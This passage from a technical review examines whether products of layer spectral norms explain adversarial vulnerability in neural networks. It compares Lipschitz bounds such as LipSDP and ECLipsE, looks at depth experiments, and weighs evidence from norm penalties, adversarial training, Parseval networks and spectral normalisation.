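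LipSDP's bounds can be loose partly because biases cancel in its first step. It gives a bound of 3 for both ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 2), whose steepest slope is 3, and ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), whose steepest slope is 1. The product bound for both is 5.1. Kuang and colleagues report that Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler (October 2026) combine semidefinite programming with an exponential-time algorithm to reduce some of the weaknesses they describe.

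Kuang and colleagues also cite Fazlyab and colleagues for the claim that the product can be loose by a factor of more than 10²⁰. The figure they refer to shows bounds for an untrained network with 100 hidden layers and weights drawn at random from a normal distribution. Fazlyab and colleagues don't mention a factor of 10²⁰ when they discuss the figure. Such a factor is plausible, since overestimating by a factor of 1.6 per layer compounds to 2.6 × 10²⁰ over 100 layers. But this is evidence about random weights, and training could make the product more or less loose.

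### Faster methods between the product and LipSDP

A ReLU is the sum of a straight line with slope ½ and a remainder whose slope is −½ or ½. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) uses splits like this, called loop transformations, as a compromise between the product bound and LipSDP. With one hidden layer, the straight line contributes half the norm of W₂W₁, and the remainder contributes at most half the product of the norms of W₂ and W₁. The resulting bound, which doesn't require a semidefinite program, is the average of ‖W₂W₁‖ and ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖. For the two-unit network, it is (1.41 + 4.24) / 2 = 2.83.

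*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) breaks LipSDP's large optimisation problem into a sequence of small ones, one per layer. It passes a matrix from each layer to the next, whereas the product bound passes only one number, the largest length that a change can have reached. The matrix limits the change separately in each direction, so a later layer that responds only to weakly stretched directions contributes less. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the small optimisation problems with a formula that needs about one matrix norm per layer. Xu and Sivaranjani report that both versions are much faster than earlier methods and give comparable bounds.

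*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, by Syed and Hu, shows that the product bound and ECLipsE-Fast correspond to different choices of the multipliers λᵢ that satisfy LipSDP's matrix condition. Any such choice gives a valid bound. LipSDP searches all of them, so its bound is never larger than either of the other two.

For one hidden layer, one of Syed and Hu's formulas uses the multiplier c / ‖W₁‖² for every unit, with c between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-Fast is the case c = 1. For the two-unit network, the formula reduces to

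bound = √(162 / (c × (18 − c)))

The bound is 3.09 at c = 1 and 2.73 at c = 1.3, and it falls to LipSDP's value of 2.25 as c approaches 2. The best c varies between networks, so Syed and Hu try several values of c and several other formulas, and keep the smallest bound.

They tested this on MNIST networks with three layers:

| Units per layer | ECLipsE-Fast | Best of Syed and Hu's bounds |
|---|---|---|
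| 100 | 18.79 | 17.32 |
| 200 | 19.66 | 19.04 |
| 300 | 19.50 | 18.44 |
| 400 | 19.92 | 18.92 |

The gains are between 3% and 8%, and the bounds hardly change as the network gets wider. Syed and Hu also generated random networks with 100 units per layer. Their best upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant were 0.30 for 20 layers, 37.43 for 50 layers, 5.21 for 75 layers and 67.64 for 100 layers. Each network was a new random draw, which may be why the bounds do not rise steadily with depth. Syed and Hu do not list the spectral-norm products, so these results do not show how loose the products are.

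ECLipsE can handle convolutional layers only by writing out each layer's full matrix, which is very large. Xu and Sivaranjani leave residual networks, such as ResNet-50, to later work.

### Rebalancing a trained MNIST network

Rebalancing can also tighten the product. Kuang and colleagues measured the effect on a ReLU network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs. They trained it on MNIST to at least 97% test accuracy, then searched for the 200 positive factors, one per hidden unit, that minimized the product.

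| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | – |
| Product after rebalancing | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

The product is 1.5 times the ECLipsE bound, so it overstates the true constant by at least that factor. Kuang and colleagues say that rebalancing accounts for more than half of the improvement from semidefinite programming. This is true of absolute differences, since rebalancing removes 4.84 of the 8.90 between the product and ECLipsE. Its share is just under half when measured by ratios, which is how looseness compounds. Kuang and colleagues add that the gap between the rebalanced product and ECLipsE almost disappears for networks trained in other ways, for example with an optimiser that adapts its step size to each weight.

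These bounds do not show how loose the product is overall, because the measurement includes no lower bound. If the network's steepest gradient were 9, the product would be three times that value and the ECLipsE bound would be twice that value.

LipSDP-Neuron gives the same result before and after rebalancing because its separate multipliers can compensate for any rescaling of individual units. LipSDP-Layer cannot do this, so its bound can be much too large when a network is badly scaled.

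### Depth and network size

The overestimate in this network, a factor of at least 1.5, is small compared with the factor of about 1,100 in Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network. Depth is the most likely explanation, although the networks also differ in width, number of inputs and task. In the four fully connected networks with two inputs, the product's overestimate works out to a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 per ReLU layer, and these factors multiply across layers.

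*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) finds similar growth in ReLU networks that approximate the function x² more closely as layers are added. For one construction of these networks, every upper bound the paper evaluates grows exponentially with depth, except one that grows linearly. For another construction, that same bound equals the exact Lipschitz constant, which can be calculated from the network's structure.

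These results are limited by the size of the networks tested. The near-exact values come from networks with two inputs and at most ten layers of 20 units. The guaranteed bounds for trained networks come from fully connected MNIST classifiers with at most five hidden layers. For the ten-layer convolutional network and AlexNet, SeqLip provides only approximate bounds, which are still very large.

The overestimate in the small networks also does not account for the whole gap for ResNet-50. At a factor of 2.2 per ReLU layer, the overestimate over 49 layers would be about 6 × 10¹⁶, far short of 40 orders of magnitude. The rest would have to come from a larger overestimate per layer, from the residual blocks and batch normalisation, which Scaman and Virmaux's small networks lack, or from steep regions that the samples missed.

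## Networks of different depth: predicted and measured vulnerability

If the product of the layer norms explains why deep networks are easy to attack, each added layer should make a network easier to attack by a predictable amount. Suppose every layer has norm 3, the margins are the same at every depth, and the product tracks the true sensitivity. Each added layer then divides the distance to the nearest adversarial example by 3. Adding 5 layers divides it by 243, and adding 20 divides it by about 3.5 billion.

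This prediction doesn't need a tight bound. If the product were 1,000 times too large at every depth, distances would still shrink threefold per layer. It fails if the overestimate or the margins grow with depth as well. Leaving out the fixed factor √2,

distance ≈ margin / slope = margin × overestimate / product

Here the slope is the rate at which the margin shrinks toward the decision boundary, and the overestimate is the product of spectral norms divided by that slope. A larger product means a nearer boundary only if the margin and the overestimate do not grow with it.

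### The digit classifiers of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues attacked MNIST classifiers that had one, two or three weight matrices and measured the average distortion that brought each classifier's accuracy on the training images down to 0%. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the Euclidean length of a change is 28 times its distortion.

| Classifier | Weight matrices | Test error | Average distortion | Euclidean length |
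|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 10⁻² | 1 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Autoencoder layer of 400 units, then a classifier | 2 | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 3 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 3 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |

The linear classifier with the weakest decay has almost the same attack distance as the two networks with three weight matrices. If each extra layer had doubled the sensitivity at a fixed margin, the attack distance for those networks would have been only about 0.016. The measured distances correspond to a change of about 3% per layer, a decrease for one network and an increase for the other.

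That difference is within the variation between networks of the same depth. In another experiment, Szegedy and colleagues trained the 100-unit architecture separately on two halves of the MNIST training set, and the distortions were 0.062 and 0.058.

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of linear classifier. The 100-unit network is 2.4 times easier to attack than the classifier with decay 1, a ratio that would fit a factor of about 1.55 per layer. Weight decay therefore changed the distance more than depth did. The classifier with decay 10⁻⁴ is the closest in weight decay to the deeper networks, which had decays of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, but its test error is more than four times theirs.

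The attack may also have made the deeper networks look more robust than they are. Its optimiser finds the true minimum when the loss is a convex function of the image, as it is for a linear softmax classifier. For networks with hidden layers it finds only an approximate minimum, so closer adversarial examples may exist.

The hidden units in these networks are sigmoids, whose steepest slope is 1/4. With two hidden layers, the bound is therefore the product of the weight matrices' norms divided by 16, and adding a hidden layer whose weight matrix has a norm below 4 lowers the bound. Without the norms for these classifiers, we can't tell whether the product rose from one weight matrix to three, or by how much.

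The table is therefore evidence against a large loss of robustness per layer in small digit classifiers, but it does not rule out a small one. A loss of 3% per layer would be hard to detect at this depth, yet over 50 layers it would make attack distances about five times shorter.

Random noise did less damage to the deeper networks. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on 15.6% of images for the linear classifier with decay 10⁻⁴, but on only 5% and 4.3% for the networks with 100 and 200 units per layer. (The 2013 paper gives the noise level that left a classifier 51% accurate as 1, not the 0.1 in the Carnegie Mellon slides.)

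### Adding layers one at a time

Khromov and Singh trained ReLU networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on the short signals of MNIST1D, with four copies at each depth. From two hidden layers onwards, the spectral-norm product, the largest Jacobian norm over the training inputs and the average Jacobian norm all rose with depth in the trained networks. Power laws fitted to the three quantities had exponents of 3.33, 2.03 and 1.19, respectively. The table uses these exponents, and those for the networks before training, to show the change from two hidden layers to five.

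| Quantity | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| Largest Jacobian norm | 0.10 times | 6.4 times |
| Average Jacobian norm | 0.07 times | 3.0 times |

The trained networks became steeper with depth, but the product overestimated the increase by a factor of about 3.3. Khromov and Singh describe the growth as close to a power law, which would be slower than exponential in very deep networks. Four depths are too few to distinguish the two, because an exponential with a factor of 2.8 per layer would also raise the product about 21-fold.

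Before training, the gradients instead shrank with depth. PyTorch's default starting weights would produce about this pattern. They have variance 1/(3n) for a layer with n inputs, so a ReLU layer multiplies the squared length of a small change by about 1/6, and its length by about 0.41. Three extra layers therefore shrink the gradient to about 0.07 of its size. Each hidden weight matrix still has a spectral norm of about 1.15, so the product of the norms rises slowly with depth while the typical gradient shrinks quickly.

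Training reversed this trend. Khromov and Singh conclude that a network's starting weights are not enough to explain how depth affects the trained function.

They did not attack these networks or report their margins. If the margins were the same at every depth, a threefold rise in the average Jacobian norm would suggest that typical attack distances fell to roughly a third. If the margins also tripled, the distances would hardly have changed.

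### Margins and slopes

If an image has a margin of 5, and the margin falls by 2 for each unit of distance in the steepest direction, the boundary is 2.5 away. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 raises the margin to 50, the slope to 20 and the product of spectral norms tenfold, but the boundary is still 2.5 away. Another network with the same product as this rescaled one could have a slope of 20 but a margin of only 5, which would put the boundary 0.25 away.

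Ordinary training produces the first kind of growth. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified image is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and about 2 × 10⁻²² at a margin of 50. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its scores therefore reduces the loss further without moving any boundary. Khromov and Singh note that the loss reaches its minimum only as the weights grow to infinity.

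They also trained networks with a squared-error loss, whose targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so inflating the scores no longer reduces the loss. The Lipschitz bounds were only marginally lower than with log-loss and still grew during training. Score growth alone therefore does not explain why trained networks get steeper, and some of the added steepness may bring the decision boundary closer to the inputs.

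The ratio of margin to slope gives the exact distance only if the slope stays constant between the image and the boundary. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the estimate is good when the image and the boundary lie in the same linear piece, or in pieces with similar gradients.

### Random networks at different depths

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, study this ratio for untrained networks with normally distributed weights, no biases and one output, whose sign is the predicted label. Without biases, the output at x equals the dot product of the gradient and x. Its size is therefore

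|f(x)| = ‖∇f(x)‖ × ‖x‖ × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the input. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives the distance to a change of sign, if the gradient stays the same along the way. This distance is ‖x‖ × |cos θ|, and the layer norms have cancelled. Bartlett and colleagues point out that rescaling the random weights changes nothing in the ratio between the length of the input and the length of the perturbation that flips the sign.

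In a random network the gradient points in a random direction, so |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d for an input with d values. The attack distance is then about 3.6% of the input's length for a 784-pixel image, and a smaller share for larger images. On this account, random networks are vulnerable because their inputs have many dimensions, and a linear function with random weights is vulnerable for the same reason.

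The theorem covers networks of any fixed depth if no layer is too narrow compared with the widest one. With high probability, a step along the gradient flips the sign of the network's output, and the step's length is at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d. Most of the proof shows that the gradient barely changes within a large enough ball around x. The constant grows exponentially with depth. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the attack distance, this growth doesn't prove that deeper networks are safer, but it doesn't support the idea that attack distances shrink with each layer either.

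Adversarial examples disappear in extremely deep random networks. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if a random network has at least d³ layers, where d is the input dimension, and the layers are wide enough, then with probability at least 0.9 its output is almost the same for every input of length 1. No small perturbation can then change the label. For MNIST images, d³ is about 480 million, so the result matters only as a counterexample.

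The cause is that wide random ReLU layers pull inputs together. Two inputs at an angle φ leave such a layer at an angle whose cosine is about

(sin φ)/π + (1 − φ/π) × cos φ

The angle between two perpendicular inputs falls to about 71 degrees after the first layer and about 29 degrees after ten. Relative to the typical size of the signal, the product of spectral norms grows by a factor of about 2.83 per layer. As depth increases, the sensitivity predicted by the product keeps growing while the function becomes almost constant.

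Random networks of moderate depth have small adversarial perturbations. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity changes between the two extremes and whether trained networks stay close enough to linear to be vulnerable for the same reason. Dirksen and colleagues also leave trained ReLU networks to future work.

### Initialisation and average robustness

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, find that the effect of depth on robustness depends on the starting weights. They measure perturbation stability, the average first-order change in the output when the input is randomly perturbed within a small ball. A larger value means less robustness. Their theory mainly covers lazy training, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values.

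Their upper bound on this measure can grow polynomially with depth under He initialisation. Under LeCun initialisation, which halves the variance of every weight, the bound shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer. They confirmed both trends in fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers trained on MNIST.

The theoretical difference is mostly a matter of scale. Zhu and colleagues' networks have no biases, and He weights are √2 times as large as LeCun weights, so a ten-layer He network starts out as a LeCun network with every score multiplied by (√2)¹⁰ = 32. At initialisation, the two networks therefore make the same predictions and have the same attack distances, although their perturbation stability differs 32-fold. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that with LeCun initialisation the signal fades from layer to layer, which makes deep networks hard to train.

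Dividing the measure by the margin would remove this effect. The measure also averages over random directions, whereas an attacker chooses the steepest one. In d dimensions, the slope along a random direction is typically only about 1/√d of the gradient's length. These results are therefore better evidence of how output scale varies with depth than of how far an attacker has to move an image.

A comparison with earlier theory in the same paper bears more directly on the product. Huang and colleagues had derived a bound in 2021 that, converted to perturbation stability, equals 2^((3L−5)/2) × √m for L layers of width m. It grows by a factor of 2^(3/2) ≈ 2.83 per layer, which is also the spectral norm of each hidden layer at the initialisation that Zhu and colleagues use for the comparison. Their own bound is

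√(L³m/o) × e^(−m/L³) + 1

where o is the number of outputs. With 10 layers, 16,384 units per layer and 10 outputs, the older formula gives about 740,000 and the newer one about 1, leaving aside fixed constants. The exponential growth came from the older proof, since a better proof for the same kind of network removes it.

### Trained classifiers

Experimental results on trained networks differ between fields. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and finds that architecture affects robustness more than size does. Networks in the same family have similar robustness despite their different depths. In the DenseNet, ResNet and Inception families, the deeper models are slightly more robust when attack size is measured by the largest change to any single pixel value.

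The product suggests the opposite for ResNets, because each additional residual block raises it. The same study finds that AlexNet, which has only eight weight layers, is the most robust of the 18 models. This is consistent with depth reducing robustness, but AlexNet also differs from the others in architecture and accuracy. Comparisons within a family control for more of these differences and show no sign that depth reduces robustness.

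Two studies find that depth reduces the robustness of network intrusion detectors, which use measurements of network traffic to separate normal connections from attacks. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested networks of different depths on MNIST and the intrusion dataset CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Extra layers had no significant effect on robustness for MNIST, but they could make the intrusion detectors more vulnerable.

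*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that deeper detectors are more vulnerable on average. It measures vulnerability by attack success rate, the share of adversarial inputs that turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The average covers several input feature sets, several perturbation sizes and three attacks. FGSM takes one step along the signs of the gradient, while BIM and PGD take many small steps.

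The paper suggests that deeper networks have more convoluted decision boundaries and give attacks richer gradient pathways. An average success rate cannot test this conjecture about the shape of the boundary, and it does not show whether attack distances shrank exponentially. It counts only the inputs that an attack pushes across the boundary within its budget, so it can rise from 0 to 1 after a modest decrease in distance if most inputs lie just beyond that budget.

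The two intrusion studies are evidence that depth can reduce robustness, but they do not show that the product of layer norms is the reason. In Khromov and Singh's experiment, the product also rose steeply with depth on MNIST1D, a dataset derived from MNIST, on which the 2025 study found no significant effect of depth. If the product caused the vulnerability, one would expect some loss of robustness on MNIST too, unless the norms grew much faster in the intrusion detectors. Checking this would require the layer norms, margins and gradients of the same detectors at each depth.

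## Experiments that shrink layer norms and then attack the network

Networks of different depths also differ in their margins, accuracy and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of layer norms. A more direct test is to train the same architecture with and without a penalty on its norms, then attack both versions. Liang and Huang did this for four image classifiers, after arguing mathematically that large norms don't necessarily make a network vulnerable.

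### How the inference from norms to vulnerability can fail

The inference that Liang and Huang dispute has three steps:

large layer norms → large global Lipschitz constant → large local constant near real images → small perturbations change the prediction

They prove that the first two steps can fail. For the first, they build a ReLU network from diagonal matrices in which neighbouring matrices never have non-zero entries in the same position, such as diag(1000, 0) followed by diag(0, 1000). The first matrix keeps only the first coordinate of its input and the second matrix deletes it, so the output is always zero. Each matrix has norm 1,000, but the network's Lipschitz constant is 0, and it stays 0 however large the norms are made.

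A network that always outputs zero is useless as a classifier, but layers can also cancel each other's stretching and leave the input unchanged, as the earlier pair diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) does.

For the second step, Liang and Huang prove that a network can resist every attack of size ε on real images and still have an arbitrarily large global constant. They assume that any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, so the balls of radius ε around them don't overlap. Their reason is that if a change of size ε never alters the label a person would give, one altered image can't belong to two classes. They also cite a study that found CIFAR-10 images are much farther apart than the usual attack sizes.

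The proof then has two parts.

1. Give every point within ε of an image the number of that image's class. The regions for different classes don't touch, so this function is continuous on them. By the universal approximation theorem, some neural network matches it to within 0.1. If the prediction is the class number nearest to the output, the network is right everywhere in these regions.
2. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Choose two blocks of inputs far outside this range, one with all values between 2 and 3, and the other with all values between u and 4, where u is slightly above 3. Ask the network to output −1.1 on the first block and 0.1 on the second, again to within 0.1. Its output must then rise by at least 1 between the corner where all values are 3 and the corner where all values are u.

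A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the distance between these corners is √3072 × (u − 3). If u = 3.000001, the distance is about 0.000055 and the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 18,000. The constant grows without limit as u approaches 3. An attacker limited to real images can never reach the steep region.

Neither proof shows how often training produces such networks.

### Four classifiers with smaller norms

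Liang and Huang trained VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs. They compared an unregularised version of each network with versions trained using three kinds of norm control:

- Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights.
- Singular value clipping, which comes from the paper by Sedghi, Gupta and Long on convolutional layers, lowers any singular value above a chosen cap to that cap. It therefore limits spectral norms directly.
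- Norm decay, their own method, penalises the average of the layers' ℓ1 norms or of their ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, and the ℓ1 norm is the largest such sum in any column. Both take much less time to compute than the spectral norm of a convolutional layer.

They attacked the trained networks with AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks that counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. At the usual attack size for CIFAR-10, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8/255, almost no image was robust in any of the networks, with or without norm control. The same was true at 4/255. To see any differences between the networks, they reduced the attack size to 1/255, a single brightness step, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to √3072 / 255 ≈ 0.22.

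The table shows robust accuracy at 1/255, in per cent.

| Network | No norm control | Weight decay, 10⁻² | Clipping at 1.5 | ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻² | ℓ∞ norm decay, 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 54.1 | 56.5 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 35.2 | 33.6 | 28.6 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 23.2 |

The columns for weight decay and norm decay show the strongest penalties in the paper's main results. These penalties lowered robust accuracy in all four networks, as did the strongest clipping in those results, which used a cap of 0.5. Weight decay at this strength also raised ordinary test accuracy in every network, for example from 93.2% to 94.3% for ResNet-18. Liang and Huang conclude that controlling norms improves accuracy on new images but can slightly reduce robustness.

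This summary omits some gains. The largest in the main results was for ResNet-18, where clipping at 1.5 raised robust accuracy from 37.0% to 43.2% and ordinary accuracy from 93.2% to 94.2%. Caps of 1.0 and 2.0 also helped, and a cap of 0.1 gave 44.1% robust accuracy in the paper's appendix. But clipping made VGG-11 and RegNetX-200MF less robust at every cap. Robust accuracy was higher than in the unregularised network in 22 of the 64 combinations of network, method and strength in the main results.

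Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The weakest penalties, at 10⁻⁵, should hardly affect training, yet they moved the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 and RegNetX-200MF by up to about 4 points. Liang and Huang report one figure per setting, so it's hard to tell whether ResNet-18's 6-point gain from clipping is real. The losses of 9 to 12 points from strong weight decay in three of the networks are harder to attribute to chance.

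Liang and Huang suggest that the penalties stop a network from finding weights that make it flat around the training images. They give the example of 1/x between 0.5 and 1. Its slope reaches 4 in magnitude, so no function with Lipschitz constant 1 can fit it well. Exact values matter in that example, but a classifier only has to put its scores in the right order, which rescaling them doesn't change.

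### Batch normalisation can undo the penalty

Batch normalisation makes these results harder to interpret. During training, it divides each channel by its standard deviation σ and multiplies it by a learned number γ. If a penalty makes a convolution's weights ten times smaller, σ also becomes ten times smaller, so γ/σ becomes ten times larger. The convolution's norm has fallen by a factor of 10, but the network computes the same function.

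Liang and Huang saw signs of this in some runs, where the norms of the batch-normalisation layers exploded. They suggest that this compensated for the smaller norms elsewhere. With every convolution capped at 0.5, ten in a row have a combined norm of at most about 0.001. ResNet-18 still reached 93.6% accuracy with this cap, which would be surprising if nothing had scaled its signals back up.

They therefore repeated norm decay while holding the batch-normalisation norms at 5 or less. With ℓ1 norm decay at 10⁻², ResNet-18's accuracy was 10.4%, about chance for ten classes, compared with 92.5% without the limit on batch normalisation. With weaker penalties, its robust accuracy was between 34.3% and 39.6%, close to the unregularised 37.0%. VGG-11's robust accuracy rose from 60.2% to 64.9% at the best setting, while SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF did not improve at any setting.

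With a limit of 5 per layer, the product of the norms over ten layers can still reach almost 10 million. The experiment is therefore good evidence that mild norm penalties don't give useful robustness, but it doesn't test the effect of a small product, as networks that hold every layer's norm at 1 do.

### Layer norms after adversarial training

Liang and Huang also ran the test in the other direction. They made networks robust by a method that doesn't target norms, then measured the norms. They trained the same four architectures on CIFAR-10 with three forms of adversarial training:

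- PGD adversarial training replaces each training image with a perturbed version from a multi-step attack.
- Adversarial logit pairing also penalises differences between the scores for an image and for its perturbed version.
- TRADES trains on the original images and penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for an image and for its perturbed version.

The resulting networks had much higher robust accuracy than the ordinary ones under AutoAttack at 8/255. In Liang and Huang's plots, the robust networks' layer norms were about the same as those of the ordinary networks or larger, and much larger in SENet-18, so these networks did not need smaller layer norms to be more robust.

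This is stronger evidence than the first experiment because the attack was a normal size and the differences in robustness were large. However, the plots show ℓ∞ norms, which match the attacks but are not the norms in the spectral-norm product. For a 3 × 3 convolution with stride 1 and 64 channels in and out, the ℓ∞ norm can be anywhere from one eighth of the spectral norm to 24 times it. Larger ℓ∞ norms therefore don't guarantee larger spectral norms. Liang and Huang argue that the two kinds of norm move together, since clipping singular values also kept the ℓ1 norms steady.

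In 2017, Yoshida and Miyato found a different pattern when they compared the singular values of a flattened kernel from DenseNet, an image classifier, after several kinds of training on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training produced smaller singular values than ordinary training, and they say that the network's other matrices looked similar. Their adversarial training used a single gradient step of Euclidean length 1, while Liang and Huang used stronger methods and a different norm, so both findings may be correct. Together they suggest that adversarial training has no consistent effect on layer norms.

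### Penalising the layers or penalising the Jacobian

With large training batches, Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on layer norms raised DenseNet's ordinary test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.9% to 69.7%, but they did not attack their networks. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, attacked networks trained with this penalty and compared it with a penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image. The layer-norm penalty depends only on the weights, while the Jacobian penalty measures how much the whole network can stretch a small change to a real image, including the effects of misaligned layers and inactive units.

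The Jacobian penalty is closely related to adversarial training. Suppose an attack looks for the small change v to an image, of fixed length, that moves the scores furthest. Let J be the Jacobian at the image. Each round of the attack has three steps.

1. It runs the network forwards, which computes Jv.
2. It runs automatic differentiation backwards, which multiplies the result by the transpose of J.
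3. It moves v in the resulting direction and rescales it to the allowed length.

If the steps are very large, the old v no longer matters and each round replaces v with a rescaled JᵀJv. This is power iteration applied to the Jacobian, so training against such an attack penalises the Jacobian's largest singular value.

Roth and colleagues prove that the two kinds of training are equivalent under three conditions: the attack stays within one linear piece of the network, its step size tends to infinity, and its loss measures how far the scores move. The usual log-loss doesn't meet the third condition. They also report that the equivalence holds approximately over a much larger region than one linear piece.

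Their experiments used a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger wide residual network on CIFAR-10. They used a ten-step attack just large enough to fool the ordinary network on almost every image. They set each penalty's strength so that the penalized network's ordinary accuracy matched that of the adversarially trained network.

The network with the Jacobian penalty was as robust as the adversarially trained one, and both were much more robust than the ordinary network. The layer penalty gave no substantial gain in robustness. Roth and colleagues also measured the seven-layer network's Jacobian, up to its last hidden layer, at 200 test images. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty greatly reduced the Jacobian's singular values, while the layer penalty had almost no effect on them. Using ten rounds of power iteration for the layer penalty instead of one made no difference.

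This comparison supports Liang and Huang's conclusion with larger attacks and a penalty meant to reduce spectral norms. Like their experiments, it is limited by its use of batch-normalised networks and CIFAR-10. Another limitation is that the penalty acts on flattened kernels instead of the layers' full matrices.

Batch normalisation may explain why the layer penalty didn't reduce the Jacobian. The penalty may also have tightened the product bound without making the network less sensitive. Yoshida and Miyato found that the penalty makes a layer's singular values nearly equal. Rebalancing the pair diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) has a similar effect. It turns both matrices into the identity, which lowers the product of their spectral norms from 100 to 1 but leaves the function unchanged.

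Roth and colleagues offer a third reason. An ideal robust classifier would be almost constant around each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes. These harmless changes would make its global Lipschitz constant large, so a penalty that applies to all inputs would act mostly on the empty space. In line with this, they found that adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty enlarged the linear pieces around test images but not around random inputs.

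They present their results as confirmation that a network's vulnerability depends on its spectral properties. This holds for the Jacobian at real images, but their own comparison shows that it doesn't hold for the spectral norms of individual layers.

### Studies that report gains from controlling norms

Cisse and colleagues reported clear gains from Parseval networks, which use weight matrices with nearly orthonormal rows and weighted averages. They tested 28-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against the one-step attack FGSM, and measured the perturbation's size relative to the image's norm. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, in per cent.

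| Training | Network | No attack | Attack of 1% of image length | Attack of 2.2% of image length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 79.7 | 44.6 | 34.5 |
| Ordinary | Parseval | 80.7 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Adversarial | Standard | 79.2 | 56.7 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial | Parseval | 80.2 | 58.9 | 39.6 |

Without adversarial training, the Parseval network was about 11 points more accurate under the smaller attack and 7 points under the larger one. On CIFAR-10 the gains were about 5 and 2 points, and on a dataset of house-number photographs they were under 1 point. With adversarial training on CIFAR-100, the Parseval constraints raised accuracy slightly under the smaller attack but lowered it by 12 points under the larger one.

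Only part of the gain comes from the norms of the weight matrices. Cisse and colleagues also trained networks with nearly orthonormal rows but ordinary sums in the residual blocks. On CIFAR-100, these reached 50.0% accuracy under the smaller attack, about halfway between the standard network's 44.6% and the full Parseval network's 55.4%. The other half of the gain comes from replacing the sums with weighted averages, which lowers the product bound but also changes the architecture. Under the larger attack, the networks with only orthonormal rows reached 33.0%, slightly worse than with no constraint.

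Cisse and colleagues also used a weak, one-step attack. They chose it partly because its adversarial examples transfer between networks, which makes it a reasonable model of an attacker who doesn't know the network. But one step corresponds to a single round of power iteration, and Roth and colleagues point out that one round usually approximates the direction of greatest stretch poorly. A network that resists a one-step attack can therefore still do badly against a ten-step one. Liang and Huang read the same results as showing small improvements in most cases and losses in some. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes Parseval networks as more robust than standard ones, without mentioning the one-step attack or the losses.

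Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, found gains against a stronger attack. They combined adversarial training with spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix to control its spectral norm. Their version handles convolutions with any stride and padding, so it doesn't rely on flattened kernels. For an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, the improvements in test accuracy under attack were:

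- 9 percentage points for a one-step attack of Euclidean length 2.44
- 11 points for a multi-step attack of the same length
- 4 points for an attack that pays a penalty for long perturbations instead of having a fixed limit

They also ran experiments on MNIST and a dataset of house numbers, and with other architectures including Inception and ResNet. They report better results with spectral normalisation in almost all of them.

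Farnia and colleagues were addressing a different problem from the one in the 2013 argument. Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new images. To limit this gap, they start from a bound on the difference between training and test error. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the bound without attacks is

gap ≤ (B × P / γ) × √(d² × h × ln(dh) × S / n)

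Here P is the product of spectral norms, γ is a margin that the training images should exceed, B is the largest input length, d is the number of layers, h is their width, and n is the number of training images. S is the sum over layers of the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. Because the bound divides P by γ, rescaling the scores does not change the bound. For networks under attack, the bound has another factor that grows with the size of the attack and with the layer norms.

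Like the certified radius, this bound is informative only when P is small enough. The theorems for networks under attack also require smooth activations, so they don't cover ReLU. In their experiments, however, Farnia and colleagues found similar results for ReLU and a smooth alternative.

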